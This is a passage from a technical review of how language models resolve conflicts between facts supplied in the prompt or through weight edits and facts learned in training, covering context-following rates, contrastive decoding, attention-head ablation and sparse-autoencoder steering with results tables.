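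That may be right, but the two prompts also differ in wording. Only the earlier-turn version includes "New source disagrees," which points out the conflict and attributes the new fact to an unnamed source. That might also make a cautious reader hesitate. The experiment can't separate the effect of those three words on the drop from the effect of the model's own earlier answer. Llama's overall rate was slightly higher with the earlier turn (72.5%) than with the quoted answer (70.0%).

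Either way, it is safer to state the new fact in the prompt before the model has answered. A correction made halfway through a conversation is less likely to work, especially if it concerns somebody famous.

### Telling the model which source to trust

Instructions had a much larger effect than popularity. Jeripity Venkata gave the models 100 of the questions with the same false sentence and changed only the instruction. When the prompt told them to rely on the document, none of the five models went back to its old answer. When it told them to rely on their own knowledge, the published rates at which they still followed the document were 6.1% for GPT-5.5, 7.6% for Claude, 11.8% for Gemini, 50.6% for Llama and 70.8% for DeepSeek.

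These rates appear to leave out replies that matched neither the false answer nor the old one. The results by popularity group, which include all replies, give 5 false answers in 100 for GPT-5.5 and Claude each, 6 for Gemini, 41 for Llama and 63 for DeepSeek. Gemini's 11.8% would then be 6 out of 51 replies, and nearly half of its 100 replies would have matched neither answer. The swing is still very large for the three commercial models. It also shows that Gemini can disregard a false sentence, though it almost never does so without being told to.

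Popularity mattered again when the models had to use their own knowledge. Llama gave the false answer for 55.9% of obscure subjects and 27.3% of famous ones. For DeepSeek, the rates were 76.5% and 39.4%.

### What the popularity gradient leaves open

A false sentence can only override a fact that the model holds. In a closed-book test, GPT-5.5 answered 62.0% of the 450 questions correctly, Claude 52.0%, Llama 49.1%, Gemini 46.2% and DeepSeek 39.6%. On the other questions, the false sentence often replaced a wrong guess or filled a gap, which is much easier than overriding real knowledge. The rates near 99% are therefore weaker evidence about strongly held facts than they seem, although Claude and GPT-5.5 also reached 98.7% on famous subjects, where they should know the most.

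The gradient has the same problem, because models may know more facts about famous subjects. If they do, they would follow the prompt less often as popularity rises, even if every known fact were equally resistant to the prompt. Jeripity Venkata did compare the questions each model had got right without a supplied passage with those it had got wrong. Llama followed the false sentence on 83.0% of the questions it had got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right. The other four models showed no significant difference. But this comparison used the quoted-answer prompt, under which Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost never resisted the false sentence, so it was unlikely to reveal a difference in those models. The same comparison on the earlier-turn results would be much more informative.

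Page views are also only a rough measure of how strongly a model holds a fact. A famous actor's page can get many visits even if the model's training data rarely names the actor's mother. Jeripity Venkata tried a second measure, the number of edits to the subject's Wikidata entry, reasoning that a model should hold disputed or changing facts less firmly. The edit count was not a significant predictor once page views were in the regression (β = 0.02, p = 0.89). But it covers the whole entry, so most of the edits may be unrelated to the fact in question.

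The study doesn't test whether a new fact carries through to its consequences, since every question asks for a name that appears in the false sentence. All five models date from May 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

### Finding the new answer and still not choosing it

To make sure that each question involved a real conflict, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, asked each of six models in several wordings whether a given answer was correct. They kept a question only if the model consistently accepted one answer and rejected the alternative. They then paired each question with a passage that supported the model's answer, plausibly contradicted it, or contradicted it with something far-fetched. If a model's answer was that a boulder made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible alternative was the pull of Mars's gravity, and a far-fetched one was a dance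 party.

In one task the model only had to copy the sentence that contained the answer. In another it had to choose among four options, with instructions to use only the passage. The copying scores below measure word overlap with an accepted sentence, and the choosing scores are the percentage of correct choices.

| Model | Copying, passage agrees | Copying, plausible conflict | Choosing, passage agrees | Choosing, plausible conflict | Choosing, far-fetched conflict |
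|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 76.7 | 77.3 | 65.3 | 28.5 | 38.2 |
| OLMo2-7B | 54.4 | 66.2 | 56.8 | 48.9 | 55.1 |
| OLMo2-13B | 67.4 | 67.3 | 25.9 | 16.0 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.1 | 71.4 | 78.8 | 47.2 | 42.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78.4 | 79.5 | 87.4 | 70.2 | 41.6 |

Conflict between the passage and what a model had learned in training hardly affected copying, but it lowered every model's accuracy at choosing, even though the task explicitly called for the passage's answer. GPT-5.2, the only commercial model in the study, scored about 31 points lower with far-fetched passages than with passages that agreed with its training. A high context-following rate on questions that a model can answer by copying may therefore overstate how well it uses the new fact elsewhere.

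Correct guesses from memory can explain part of the drop. A model that misreads a passage can still answer correctly from memory if the passage agrees with what it learned, but not if the passage contradicts it. Accuracy would therefore be lower on contradicting passages even if the model never favored its learned answer over the one in the passage. The result for Mistral-7B is also uncertain. When Sun and colleagues varied the forcefulness of the instruction, Mistral-7B did better on plausible contradictions than on agreeing passages (57.5 against 44.8 with neutral wording), the reverse of the main experiment. They still describe the overall pattern as unchanged.

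A more persuasive passage helped most of the models. When Sun and colleagues added an explanation of why the new answer was right, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on plausible conflicts rose from 70.2% to 85.5%. Repeating the original passage until it was as long as the version with the explanation often worked as well or better.

When the prompt told models to ignore the passage and answer from their own belief, a persuasive passage lowered their scores. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with a far-fetched one and 33.7% with a plausible one. By contrast, GPT-5.5 gave Jeripity Venkata's false answer only about 5 times in 100 under a similar instruction. The two studies used different models and scoring, but they also used different kinds of text. Sun and colleagues used realistic passages, while Jeripity Venkata used one random claim and warned that it might be wrong. An instruction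 to disregard text in the prompt probably works best when that text isn't very convincing.

When a model grades these experiments, a conflict between the prompt and its training can also distort the scores. As a grader, GPT-4o marked one answer wrong for recommending sandpaper for a decayed tooth, although the answer matched the passage. On 50 examples, its agreement with human graders was 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, while two humans reached 0.90 with each other. Studies that use a model to grade counterfactual edits run the same risk, because the answer that should be marked correct is false in the real world.

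### Facts in the weights meet the same resistance

A better measure of how strongly a model holds a fact is the probability it gives to the old answer before any edit. Cheng, Shi and Li (2026), in *The Override Gap*, used this measure to test Doc-to-LoRA, a method that puts a document into a model's weights. A second network reads the document and, in under a second, produces a correction to some of the model's weight matrices:

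W̃ = W + (α/r)BA

Here B and A are narrow matrices of rank r = 8, and α is a fixed scale. The model then answers questions without the document in its prompt.

Gemma-2B, a small Google model, answered 96.7% of questions correctly when the documents were about invented companies and people. It did far worse on 194 questions where the document contradicted something the model already knew. Cheng and colleagues first sorted these questions by hand into three groups, based on how strongly the fact was held. Accuracy was 57.8% for lightly held facts, such as the host city of a future Olympics, 55.7% for the middle group, and 46.4% for strongly held facts, such as the chemical formula of water.

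On the same questions, accuracy fell from 68% where the model's probability for the old answer was lowest to 16% where it was highest. Accuracy differed by only 11 points when the questions were sorted by how common the old answer is as a word. Rough proxies for how strongly a model holds a fact can therefore hide most of the effect, and page views may do the same in the PopQA results.

Mistral-7B's accuracy seemed to drop suddenly rather than gradually as beliefs got stronger. It was 55%, 59% and 58% in the three groups with weaker beliefs and 19% in the group with the strongest. That last group contained only 16 questions, so the exact shape of the drop is uncertain.

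Cheng and colleagues explain the failures with a simple inequality. Let Δ_prior be the old answer's lead over the new one in the model's token scores before the edit, and Δ_edit the amount by which the edit shifts that gap. The new answer wins if

Δ_edit > Δ_prior

Doc-to-LoRA learns from documents without treating conflicts specially, so it doesn't push harder toward the new answer when the old one has a bigger lead. The inequality only restates the condition that the new answer ends up with the higher score, so it was almost certain to predict the outcome on all 194 questions, though Cheng and colleagues count this as strong support. Their better evidence comes from making the correction larger. When they multiplied it by 1.75 in the quarter of layers where it was already strongest, accuracy on the most firmly held facts rose from 46.4% to 60.9%, and with a factor of 3 it reached 76.8%.

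In a side result, Cheng and colleagues found that ordinary Doc-to-LoRA scored 92.8% on 500 questions from CounterFact but 42.5% on 40 famous facts written in a similar style. They attribute the high score to the model holding the CounterFact facts weakly. If they are right, the scores reported in most editing research give little evidence about whether an edit can override strongly held facts, whether the edit is in the weights or in the prompt.

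They also put the same documents in the prompt of the unedited model. The table shows Gemma-2B's accuracy in per cent.

| Facts contradicted | Document in the weights | Document in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Lightly held | 57.8 | 71.9 |
| Moderately held | 55.7 | 65.6 |
| Firmly held | 46.4 | 63.8 |

The prompt did better at every level, but Gemma-2B still failed on more than a third of the firmly held facts even with the document in its prompt. Cheng and colleagues didn't break the prompted results down by the probability of the old answer, so the true gradient could be steeper than this table shows. Mistral-7B, however, followed the document on 98.3% of 60 conflicts.

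When the prompt told Gemma-2B to trust the document over its training, accuracy on the moderately and firmly held facts rose from 63.8% to 99.2%. Cheng and colleagues object that a user has to know about a conflict before writing such an instruction. This is fair for ordinary document search, but anyone who writes an in-context edit already knows that it contradicts the old fact. Specificity is a bigger worry for editing, because these scores cover only the contradicted facts, and stronger pressure to accept an edit has often led models to apply it to neighbouring facts as well.

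## What happens inside the model when prompt and training disagree?

When an edit contradicts what a model learned in training, the model's output depends on whether the old answer or the new one is more probable as the next token. Some edits fail because the old answer is only slightly more probable, and changing how the software scores tokens can correct many of these failures. Researchers have also identified particular parts of the network that affect which answer is more probable. Altering those parts can make a model more likely to follow the prompt, but the same part may raise the probability of the prompt's answer on one input and of the trained answer on another.

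### A contest between two tokens

A model's last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The software turns these scores into probabilities in such a way that the odds between two tokens a and b depend only on the difference between their logits z:

P(a) / P(b) = exp(zₐ − z_b)

Bi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat multi-hop questions from MQuAKE, with and without the edit in the prompt, and recorded the logits of the first tokens of the old and new answers. The edit generally raised the new answer's logit sharply, while the old answer's logit stayed about the same or fell somewhat. Their paper includes four examples, two successes and two failures.

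| Edit in the prompt | Old answer's logit | New answer's logit | New answer's final lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Cherry is a citizen of Bulgaria | United States: 16.641 → 12.211 | Bulgaria: 5.586 → 18.500 | 6.289 |
| The official language of the United Kingdom is Italian | English: 20.219 → 19.875 | Italian: 10.461 → 20.179 | 0.304 |
| The official language of France is English | French: 19.266 → 17.578 | English: 12.211 → 17.062 | −0.516 |
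| London is in Australia | Europe: 27.391 → 22.730 | Australia: 13.734 → 18.094 | −4.636 |

The question for the third edit asks for the official language of Marcellin Champagnat's country, which is France. Without the edit, "French" leads "English" by 7.055, or odds of about 1,160 to 1. With the edit, that lead falls to 0.516, or about 1.7 to 1. The edit removes nearly all of the old answer's advantage, but software that always picks the most probable token will still output "French".

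Bi and colleagues say edits typically fail because of an extremely small remaining gap, but their own examples are mixed. "English" is only slightly less probable than the top answer, while "Europe" is still about 100 times as probable as "Australia".

The London example also doesn't fit the general pattern, since the logit for "Europe" fell by more than the logit for "Australia" rose. But adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the effect of an edit depends on how far it closes the gap between the two answers' logits. The London edit closed the gap between "Australia" and "Europe" by 9.021, while the gap between "English" and "French" closed by only 6.539. The London edit still failed by more, because "Europe" had started 13.657 ahead. This matches Cheng and colleagues' inequality, under which an edit has to shift the scores by more than the old answer's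 original lead.

### Subtracting the unprompted answer

To rescue edits that fall short, Bi and colleagues proposed DeCK (Decoding by Contrasting Knowledge). It belongs to a family of methods called contrastive decoding, which choose each token by comparing two probability distributions. DeCK runs the model on the question with the edit, which gives probabilities P_E, and on the question alone, which gives P_B. It then scores each candidate token x as

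F(x) = log P_E(x) − γ log P_B(x)

where γ is a fixed fraction, 0.2 in the main experiments. A token that was already probable without the edit loses part of its advantage. The software adds the chosen token to both texts and repeats the process for the next one.

Differences in log-probability are the same as differences in logits, so the French example is easy to work out. The lead of "French" over "English" becomes

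0.516 − 0.2 × 7.055 = −0.895

"English" now wins, with odds of about 2.4 to 1. In terms of the earlier inequality, the edit no longer has to close the whole gap. It has to close only a fraction 1 − γ of it:

Δ_edit > (1 − γ) Δ_prior

That fraction is 80% when γ is 0.2. The French edit had closed 93% of its gap, but the London edit had closed 66%. For London, the subtraction narrows the gap by 0.2 × 13.657, or about 2.73, which leaves "Europe" ahead by about 1.9.

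DeCK also has a plausibility cut-off, which discards any token whose probability with the edit is less than 0.01 times that of the most probable token. Without this rule, the subtraction could promote nonsense, because a token that is extremely improbable without the edit gets a large bonus. The ratio for "Australia" is exp(−4.636), or about 0.0097, so the cut-off narrowly excludes it, whatever the value of γ. If there were no cut-off, a γ above 0.34 would put "Australia" ahead of "Europe".

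The full method adds a step that could help here. Before the subtraction, it raises the scores of tokens related to the words of the edit, partly to keep them above the cut-off. On Llama-2-7B, accuracy on MQuAKE-3K rose from 85.4% with IKE alone to 89.1% with the subtraction and 91.3% with both steps, so the subtraction accounts for most of the gain.

The next table gives accuracy in per cent when the model is given only one question's edits at a time. IKE is the variant with step-by-step multi-hop examples, and the hard set is a more difficult collection derived from MQuAKE.

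| Model | ROME | IKE | IKE with DeCK | Hard set: ROME | Hard set: IKE | Hard set: IKE with DeCK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 18.2 | 85.4 | 91.3 | 15.7 | 88.9 | 98.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 39.4 | 63.8 | 84.6 | 35.2 | 55.2 | 89.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5 | 31.6 | 54.7 | 12.7 | 14.3 | 45.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 28.1 | 34.1 | 46.7 | 26.3 | 15.6 | 19.2 |

DeCK improved IKE in every row of the results table, by as much as 34.5 points on the hard set. The gains were smaller and less consistent when the model worked from a full edit memory. On Mistral-7B, the ROME weight edit still did better on the hard set than the prompt, with or without DeCK.

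In one of the rescued cases, the edit makes Hoshino Gen the creator of the television show WWE Velocity, and the question is where the creator's spouse was born. With the ordinary prompt, the model wrote that the creator was "Vince McMahon, not Hoshino Gen" and answered "United States". It had clearly processed the edit but contradicted it. With DeCK, getting one token right near the start was enough to correct the rest of the chain, and the model wrote Hoshino Gen's name, recalled his wife Yui Aragaki and answered "Japan".

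DeCK is sensitive to γ. On Llama-2-13B, accuracy was 76.1% with γ at 0.1, 84.6% at 0.2 and 48.5% at 0.5, which is far below the 63.8% without DeCK. Accuracy on the 7B model followed the same pattern but varied less, at 88.7%, 91.3% and 80.2%. These figures come from the same question set as the main results, so the advantage of setting γ to 0.2 may be slightly smaller on new questions.

Running two texts in parallel made generation about 1.6 times slower. DeCK also needs the probabilities of all candidate tokens at every step, so it can't be used with services that return only text. It may also make edits less specific, because it favours whatever the edit made more probable, even on questions that the edit shouldn't affect. Bi and colleagues tested it only on questions that depend on an edit.

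### Are stronger models more stubborn?

IKE's accuracy fell from 85.4% on Llama-2-7B to 63.8% on Llama-2-13B and 31.6% on Llama-3-8B. Bi and colleagues suggest that facts learned in training are harder to override in larger and better-trained models. They didn't test this separately, for instance by measuring how much more probable the old answers were than the alternatives in each model before the edit.

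Other explanations are possible. GPT-J could recall the unedited facts in MQuAKE, but a Llama model may not recall some of them or may follow the format of the examples less well. ROME's accuracy also more than doubled between the 7B and 13B models, so the larger model wasn't harder to edit with that method.

A broader study gives some support to the suggestion about size. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open models a false statement such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the fact. Larger models preferred the true answer more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53 over six kinds of fact.

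Some of that correlation arises because small models learned fewer facts that could conflict with the prompt. Even when the prompt didn't contradict the facts, GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models couldn't name the author of any book in the test. The correlation with size was between 0.77 and 0.81 for facts about authors, founders, company headquarters and athletes' sports. It was only 0.48 for capitals and 0.43 for official languages, both of which most of the models had learned.

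The suggestion about better training has less support. Fouilhé and colleagues compared base models with versions trained further, for example to follow instructions. The further training lowered the share of memorised answers by 12.7 points on average in Qwen3 and by 5.0 in the reasoning version of Ministral-3, but raised it by 20.9 points in the instruction-tuned version of Ministral-3.

Wording had a larger effect than either factor. Qwen3-14B favoured the memorised answer in 0.0% of cases when the prompt ended with an ordinary question about the capital, but in 95.0% when it ended with "Of course, the capital of [country] is". The same model can therefore appear to follow the prompt always or almost never on the same facts, and a comparison between models that uses one prompt may mostly reflect how each responds to that prompt. Repeating the edit can also make a model more likely to follow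 it. With two copies of the false statement before the question, Pythia models of every size favoured the false answer in 85% to 97% of cases.

Bi and colleagues also built sets of stubborn facts for each Llama-2 model. They asked several questions about each edit, then put the edits where IKE failed on more than 33% of the questions in one set and those where it failed on more than 67% in another.

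| Model | Selection | ROME | IKE | IKE with DeCK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | IKE failed over 33% of the time | 17.7 | 56.4 | 72.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | IKE failed over 67% of the time | 19.3 | 37.8 | 55.9 |
| Llama-2-13B | IKE failed over 33% of the time | 42.5 | 38.9 | 70.1 |
| Llama-2-13B | IKE failed over 67% of the time | 40.2 | 29.4 | 48.5 |

ROME beat IKE on both 13B sets, but the comparison is unfair and doesn't show that weight edits are better for stubborn facts. IKE's failures determined which cases went into the test, so its score had to be low. Nobody removed the cases where ROME did well, and its scores on these sets are almost the same as its 39.4% on the full set. A set chosen from ROME's failures would probably have favoured IKE in the same way.

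The selection also includes facts that aren't strongly held, because IKE can fail on a multi-hop question when the model doesn't know another link in the chain or reasons badly. Selecting facts by the size of the old answer's lead before the edit would measure stubbornness more directly and wouldn't favour either method.

### Heads that copy and heads that recall

Logits show which answer scores highest, but not which parts of the network produced the scores. Researchers can look for components whose activity correlates with one answer or the other, but a component can be active without affecting the result. Changing a component and checking whether the answer changes is better evidence, because it tests for a causal effect.

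Much of this work concerns attention heads, the components of an attention layer that each take information from earlier tokens and add it to the vector at the current position. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied these heads using prompts such as one that states that the capital of France is Rome and then asks for the capital. They used only countries whose real capital the model knew.

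They first switched off parts of GPT-2 XL a few layers at a time. The early feed-forward layers mattered most at the words of the prompt, while the middle and late attention layers mattered most at the last token, where the model produces its answer. They then stopped the last token from attending to particular words. When the model would otherwise have answered "Paris", blocking "Rome" made "Paris" more probable, and blocking "France" in the false statement made "Paris" less probable. The name "France" therefore helped the model recall the true answer, even though it appeared in the false statement.

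Jin and colleagues used gradient-based scores to identify "memory heads", which seemed to favour the trained answer, and "context heads", which seemed to favour the prompt's answer. The heads' outputs tended to match the corresponding answers, but that evidence is correlational.

Their stronger evidence comes from removing heads. To rank the heads, they ran the model on a second prompt in which a placeholder replaced the false capital. They transferred one head's output from that run into the original run, held all the other heads fixed and measured how the balance between the two answers changed. On average over eight models, removing the heads that most favoured the answer from memory raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%. Removing the heads that most favoured the prompt's answer raised the share that relied on memory from 49.7% to 93.7%.

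Some heads therefore affect which answer the model gives, but a memory head may not retrieve facts. An earlier paper, *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024), studied a similar conflict in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B, with prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". A few heads favoured "Apple" by suppressing "Google". Increasing these heads' attention to the false answer raised the share of true answers to about 50%.

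Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, found that when the statement in the prompt is true, strengthening the same heads suppresses the true answer. The heads seem to suppress copying in general, whether or not the copied word is correct. The model gives the trained answer because the copied answer becomes weaker, not because it recalls the fact more strongly.

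The division between heads is also less clear in a newer model. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main results in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found one head that strongly favoured the false answer, while support for the true answer was spread over many heads. Without the false statement, GPT-2's top prediction was the true answer for only 5,179 of the 10,000 original prompts. In the rest, the model's recall of the true answer was too weak to compete strongly with the false statement. The main results held after they filtered these prompts out.

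Both replications found that the effect of changing a head depends on the topic, so switching off a fixed list of heads chosen on one kind of fact may do little for another. Jin and colleagues did report that heads chosen on capitals also worked for official languages, countries and continents, but these are all geographical facts. They also left open how removing heads affects the model's other abilities.

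### One head, two jobs

A head's effect can reverse, which is the most serious problem for the division. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) compared one-sentence conflicts with longer, coherent passages that support the false answer. In Gemma-2B, the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the prompt's answer in one-sentence conflicts each raised it by between 0.11 and 0.18 when removed. With coherent passages, removing two of the same heads lowered that probability, by 0.13 and 0.17.

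Removing more attention heads didn't always strengthen the effect. Li and colleagues tried to make the model give its memorised answer despite a coherent passage that contradicted it. The probability of that answer rose from 0.03 with no heads removed to 0.12 with the best single head removed and 0.24 with the best three, but fell to 0.14 with the best ten. Removing an early head changes the input to later ones, so a later head may no longer do what it did when tested alone.

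A small theoretical model shows how one head can end up with both jobs. Li and colleagues analysed a two-layer transformer that has to recall facts about a subject and also copy a token that appeared earlier in the text. The head in its second layer attends to the copied token in proportion to exp(C₁) and to the subject in proportion to exp(C₂). It then turns what it reads into scores for the copied and the recalled answer, with strengths C₃ and C₄. When a prompt calls for both operations, the recalled answer wins if

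exp(C₂) C₄ > exp(C₁) C₃

The same weights serve both tasks, so there is no separate memory head to remove. In a simplified version of the model, ordinary training produces a head that does both. Real models have many layers and heads, so this result proves only that such a mixture can arise.

The repair method JuICE (Just Run Twice) identifies attention heads that have a consistent effect across different kinds of conflict. It runs the model once without changes, saves the outputs of these heads, and adds scaled copies of them in a second run. Saving the outputs first prevents changes to early heads from affecting the outputs saved from later ones.

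NQ-Swap, which uses the altered passages of Longpre and colleagues, is the most relevant of their tests to knowledge editing. The table shows how often each model gave the passage's answer, as a percentage. Context-aware decoding is an earlier contrastive method that, like DeCK, compares the model's output with and without the passage.

| Model | No repair | Instruction to use the passage | Context-aware decoding | Removing heads | JuICE |
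|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 38.7 | 40.9 | 56.9 | 51.0 | 58.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 24.5 | 39.6 | 29.8 | 48.2 | 49.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18.5 | 33.4 | 34.7 | 25.3 | 35.3 |

JuICE came first for each model, but by less than two points. On Llama-3-8B, a plain instruction did nearly as well. JuICE's lead was 6 to 15 points when Li and colleagues averaged all five of their tests, but the other tests include completing and translating proverbs, which has little to do with editing facts.

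### Where in the network the decision appears

To find the depth at which the model's answer becomes visible, Fouilhé and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the vectors at each layer. They compared the scores of the prompt's answer and the answer learned in training. In all the model families, the scores separated clearly only in the second half of the layers.

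Signs of the conflict itself can appear earlier. In *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on the internal vectors of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B to tell whether a passage agreed with the model's memory or contradicted it. The classifiers' accuracy rose up to the middle layers and then fell.

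Both results are correlational. A classifier can pick up information that the model never uses, and the logit lens shows when an answer becomes readable, which may be after the model has computed it. Still, the results fit the experiments of Jin and colleagues, where switching off middle and late attention layers changed the answer.

### Steering a few features

Newer work changes the model's internal vectors directly. Each vector mixes many kinds of information, so Zhao and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the vector as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number measures the strength of one feature, which ideally stands for a single concept or function.

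The SpARE method collects cases where a model followed a contradicting passage and cases where it kept its own answer. It selects the features whose activity best predicts which behaviour occurred. While the model answers a new question, SpARE weakens the features associated with one behaviour and strengthens those associated with the other. The selection relies on correlation, but adjusting the features is an intervention, and it changed answers both towards the passage and towards the model's own answer.

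Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, found that many of the features chosen in this way have very little effect. In Gemma-2-9B, strengthening one feature sometimes worked better than strengthening the whole group. Their explanation is that a feature that changes the model's behaviour can also switch on others that don't, so all of them correlate with the behaviour.

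The KPI (Key Path Identification) method strengthens candidate features one at a time and records which other features become more active. It favours features that many others activate, then keeps those in the layer where steering works best or in earlier layers. This left eight features for Gemma-2-9B, whereas earlier methods could use more than 50 in a single layer.

Zhang and colleagues tested the methods on NQ-Swap questions where the model had ignored the passage, so its accuracy without steering was below 1%. They also tested conflict-free questions that the model had already answered correctly.

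| Model | Conflicts corrected: worked examples | Context-aware decoding | SpARE | KPI | Correct answers kept: SpARE | KPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 22.8 | 8.2 | 68.8 | 72.8 | 88.2 | 95.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 50.7 | 84.5 | 98.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 13.7 | 11.5 | 69.5 | 79.3 | 76.8 | 99.2 |

Steering corrected far more of these conflicts than worked examples or context-aware decoding. KPI's main advantage over SpARE is that it preserves more of the answers that were already right. It kept up to 22 percentage points more of them, but corrected only 2 to 10 points more of the conflicts. The paper's headline gain of 18% over SpARE is relative, and more than half of it comes from Gemma-2-9B on a second data set, where SpARE had picked unsuitable layers.

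Strengthening KPI's main feature in Gemma-2-9B also made most heads in a later layer attend more to the answer in the passage. This suggests that steering changes the model's answers through this extra attention, though Zhang and colleagues didn't block the attention to check.

The right answer in these tests always appears in the passage, so steering that encourages copying could do well on them without helping the model work out the consequences of an edit. If asked for the citizenship of Tesla's new CEO, for example, a model steered this way might even be more likely to answer with the CEO's name. Of the repairs in this section, only DeCK has results on multi-hop questions.

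Steering a model towards the prompt seems to take a smaller change to its internal vectors than steering it towards what it learned in training. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, averaged these vectors over sentences where a false answer was irrelevant to the subject, and again over sentences where it was relevant. They then steered three small models by adding a multiple of the difference between the two averages. A factor of −3 made the models copy from the prompt, and it worked at several positions in the text. Restoring recall took a factor of 30, worked only at the false answer itself and made the text less fluent.

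Steering towards memory sometimes worked well, however. On PopQA questions, Gemma2-2B gave the true answer up to 66% of the time after steering towards memory, and the prompt's answer up to 34% of the time after steering towards copying. The two tests used different prompts, one authoritative and one vague, so these results don't show which direction is easier in general.

*MemToC* (2026), a benchmark of conflicts between a model's memory and a tool's output, found a similar asymmetry with SpARE's method. Among cases where a Gemma model had kept its own answer, steering raised the share that followed the tool from 0.03 to 0.28. Steering towards memory gained at most 0.05 on either Gemma or Llama. This asymmetry is useful for in-context editing, where the model should follow the prompt, but a model steered towards a wrong edit may be hard to steer back.

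## Can other text, or the model's own reasoning, undo an edit?

Both can undo an edit. An edit that works when the question is asked alone can fail when the prompt also contains text related to the old answer. In one test, an 8-billion-parameter model used a correction only about a third of the time when the outdated document was still in its prompt. A model can also begin with the new fact and revert to the old one while it reasons. The most detailed evidence on related text comes from edits to a model's weights, while the evidence on outdated documents and reasoning comes mostly from edits made through the prompt.

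### Related text before a weight edit

In most tests of editing, no other text comes before the question about the fact, unlike in most real use. In *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) built a test set called CHED to see what happens when other text comes first. They took 21,782 edits from CounterFact and used Wikidata to find words linked to the subject, the old object or the new object. GPT-4o mini then wrote a sentence of at most 20 words around each linked word. If an edit changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, "Magic Johnson" is linked to Jordan, "FIBA" to basketball and "football" to soccer. A sentence about FIBA regulating international competitions may act as a distractor (text that is irrelevant to the edit or favours the old answer) even though it doesn't state the old fact.

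The main results cover only weight edits. An edit succeeds if the model mentions the new object within 50 tokens and never mentions the old one. These are the success rates, in per cent, on Llama-3-8B after 1,000 edits. CoRE is the repair Park and colleagues propose.

| Text before the test sentence | MEMIT | CoRE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9 | 92.4 |
| Names the subject | 86.4 | 89.0 |
| Names the old object | 46.4 | 55.4 |
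| Names the new object | 93.6 | 95.1 |
| Has a word linked to the subject | 82.2 | 89.0 |
| Has a word linked to the old object | 72.7 | 83.1 |
| Has a word linked to the new object | 88.0 | 93.2 |

The 46.4% figure probably overstates the damage. A model that has just read about basketball may well mention basketball again after giving the new answer, and the scoring rule counts that as a failure. The fall from 90.9% to 72.7% is better evidence, because in that case the text before the question doesn't contain the old object.

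The linked word seems to cause most of the drop in MEMIT's success rate. With the name alone, the rate was 73.2%, almost the same as with the full sentence. Words that appear in many subjects' lists lowered the rate much less than rare words did. With common words linked to the old object, it was 88.0%.

Edits failed more often when the same text was a message from the user. In a shorter test of 10 tokens, MEMIT's success rate after a sentence linked to the old object was 86.5% without chat formatting and 73.9% when the sentence was the user's message. Park and colleagues suspect that models pay more attention to users' messages because they are trained to satisfy users. But chat formatting explains some of the drop, because the rate also fell with random sentences, from 92.4% to 87.4%.

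CoRE changes how MEMIT calculates an edit. MEMIT looks for a value vector that produces the new object after several short, fairly bland openings. CoRE uses openings made from the subject, the old object and the new object, and adds a penalty:

L_prefix = (λ / LD) Σ_ℓ Σᵢ﹤ⱼ ‖hᵢ,ℓ − hⱼ,ℓ‖²

Here hᵢ,ℓ is the model's internal vector at layer ℓ after opening i, L is the number of layers, D is the length of each vector, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is small when the model represents the edited fact similarly regardless of the preceding text. CoRE recovered about 10 points when the preceding text contained words linked to the old object, and its specificity was the same as MEMIT's.

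CHED provides little evidence about edits in the prompt, because Park and colleagues left IKE out of the main comparison after it succeeded on only 0–1% of edits under their rule. That rate is strangely low, given that Nafee and colleagues saw Qwen2.5-7B output the new object for 75% of edits with IKE. After answering, the model may go on to write another example like the 32 worked examples in its prompt. Many of those 32 end in the old object, and the edit fails if the old object appears even once within 50 tokens.

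Related text can also cause the opposite error, where the new object appears in unrelated answers. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports that after a ROME edit, which also changes the model's weights, GPT-J wrongly gave the new object in more than half of the test cases where the edited subject appeared in the context. On one of the two tasks, the new object had an average probability of 48.4%, compared with 3.3% for the right answer.

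### Irrelevant facts beside an edit in the prompt

A more relevant test for in-context editing puts other new facts in the prompt alongside the one the question depends on. For example, a question about the citizenship of Tesla's CEO might come with an edit about Tesla and an unrelated one about the capital of Spain. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025) ran this test on 3,000 multi-hop questions from MQuAKE in *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA*. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over questions with two, three and four links.

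| Method | No distractors | Some distractors | More distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeLLo | 43.5 | 36.9 | 35.7 |
| EditCoT | 62.6 | 32.6 | 33.9 |
| RAE | 78.8 | 71.0 | 67.9 |
| Model trained to give only the answer | 92.0 | 50.6 | 38.4 |
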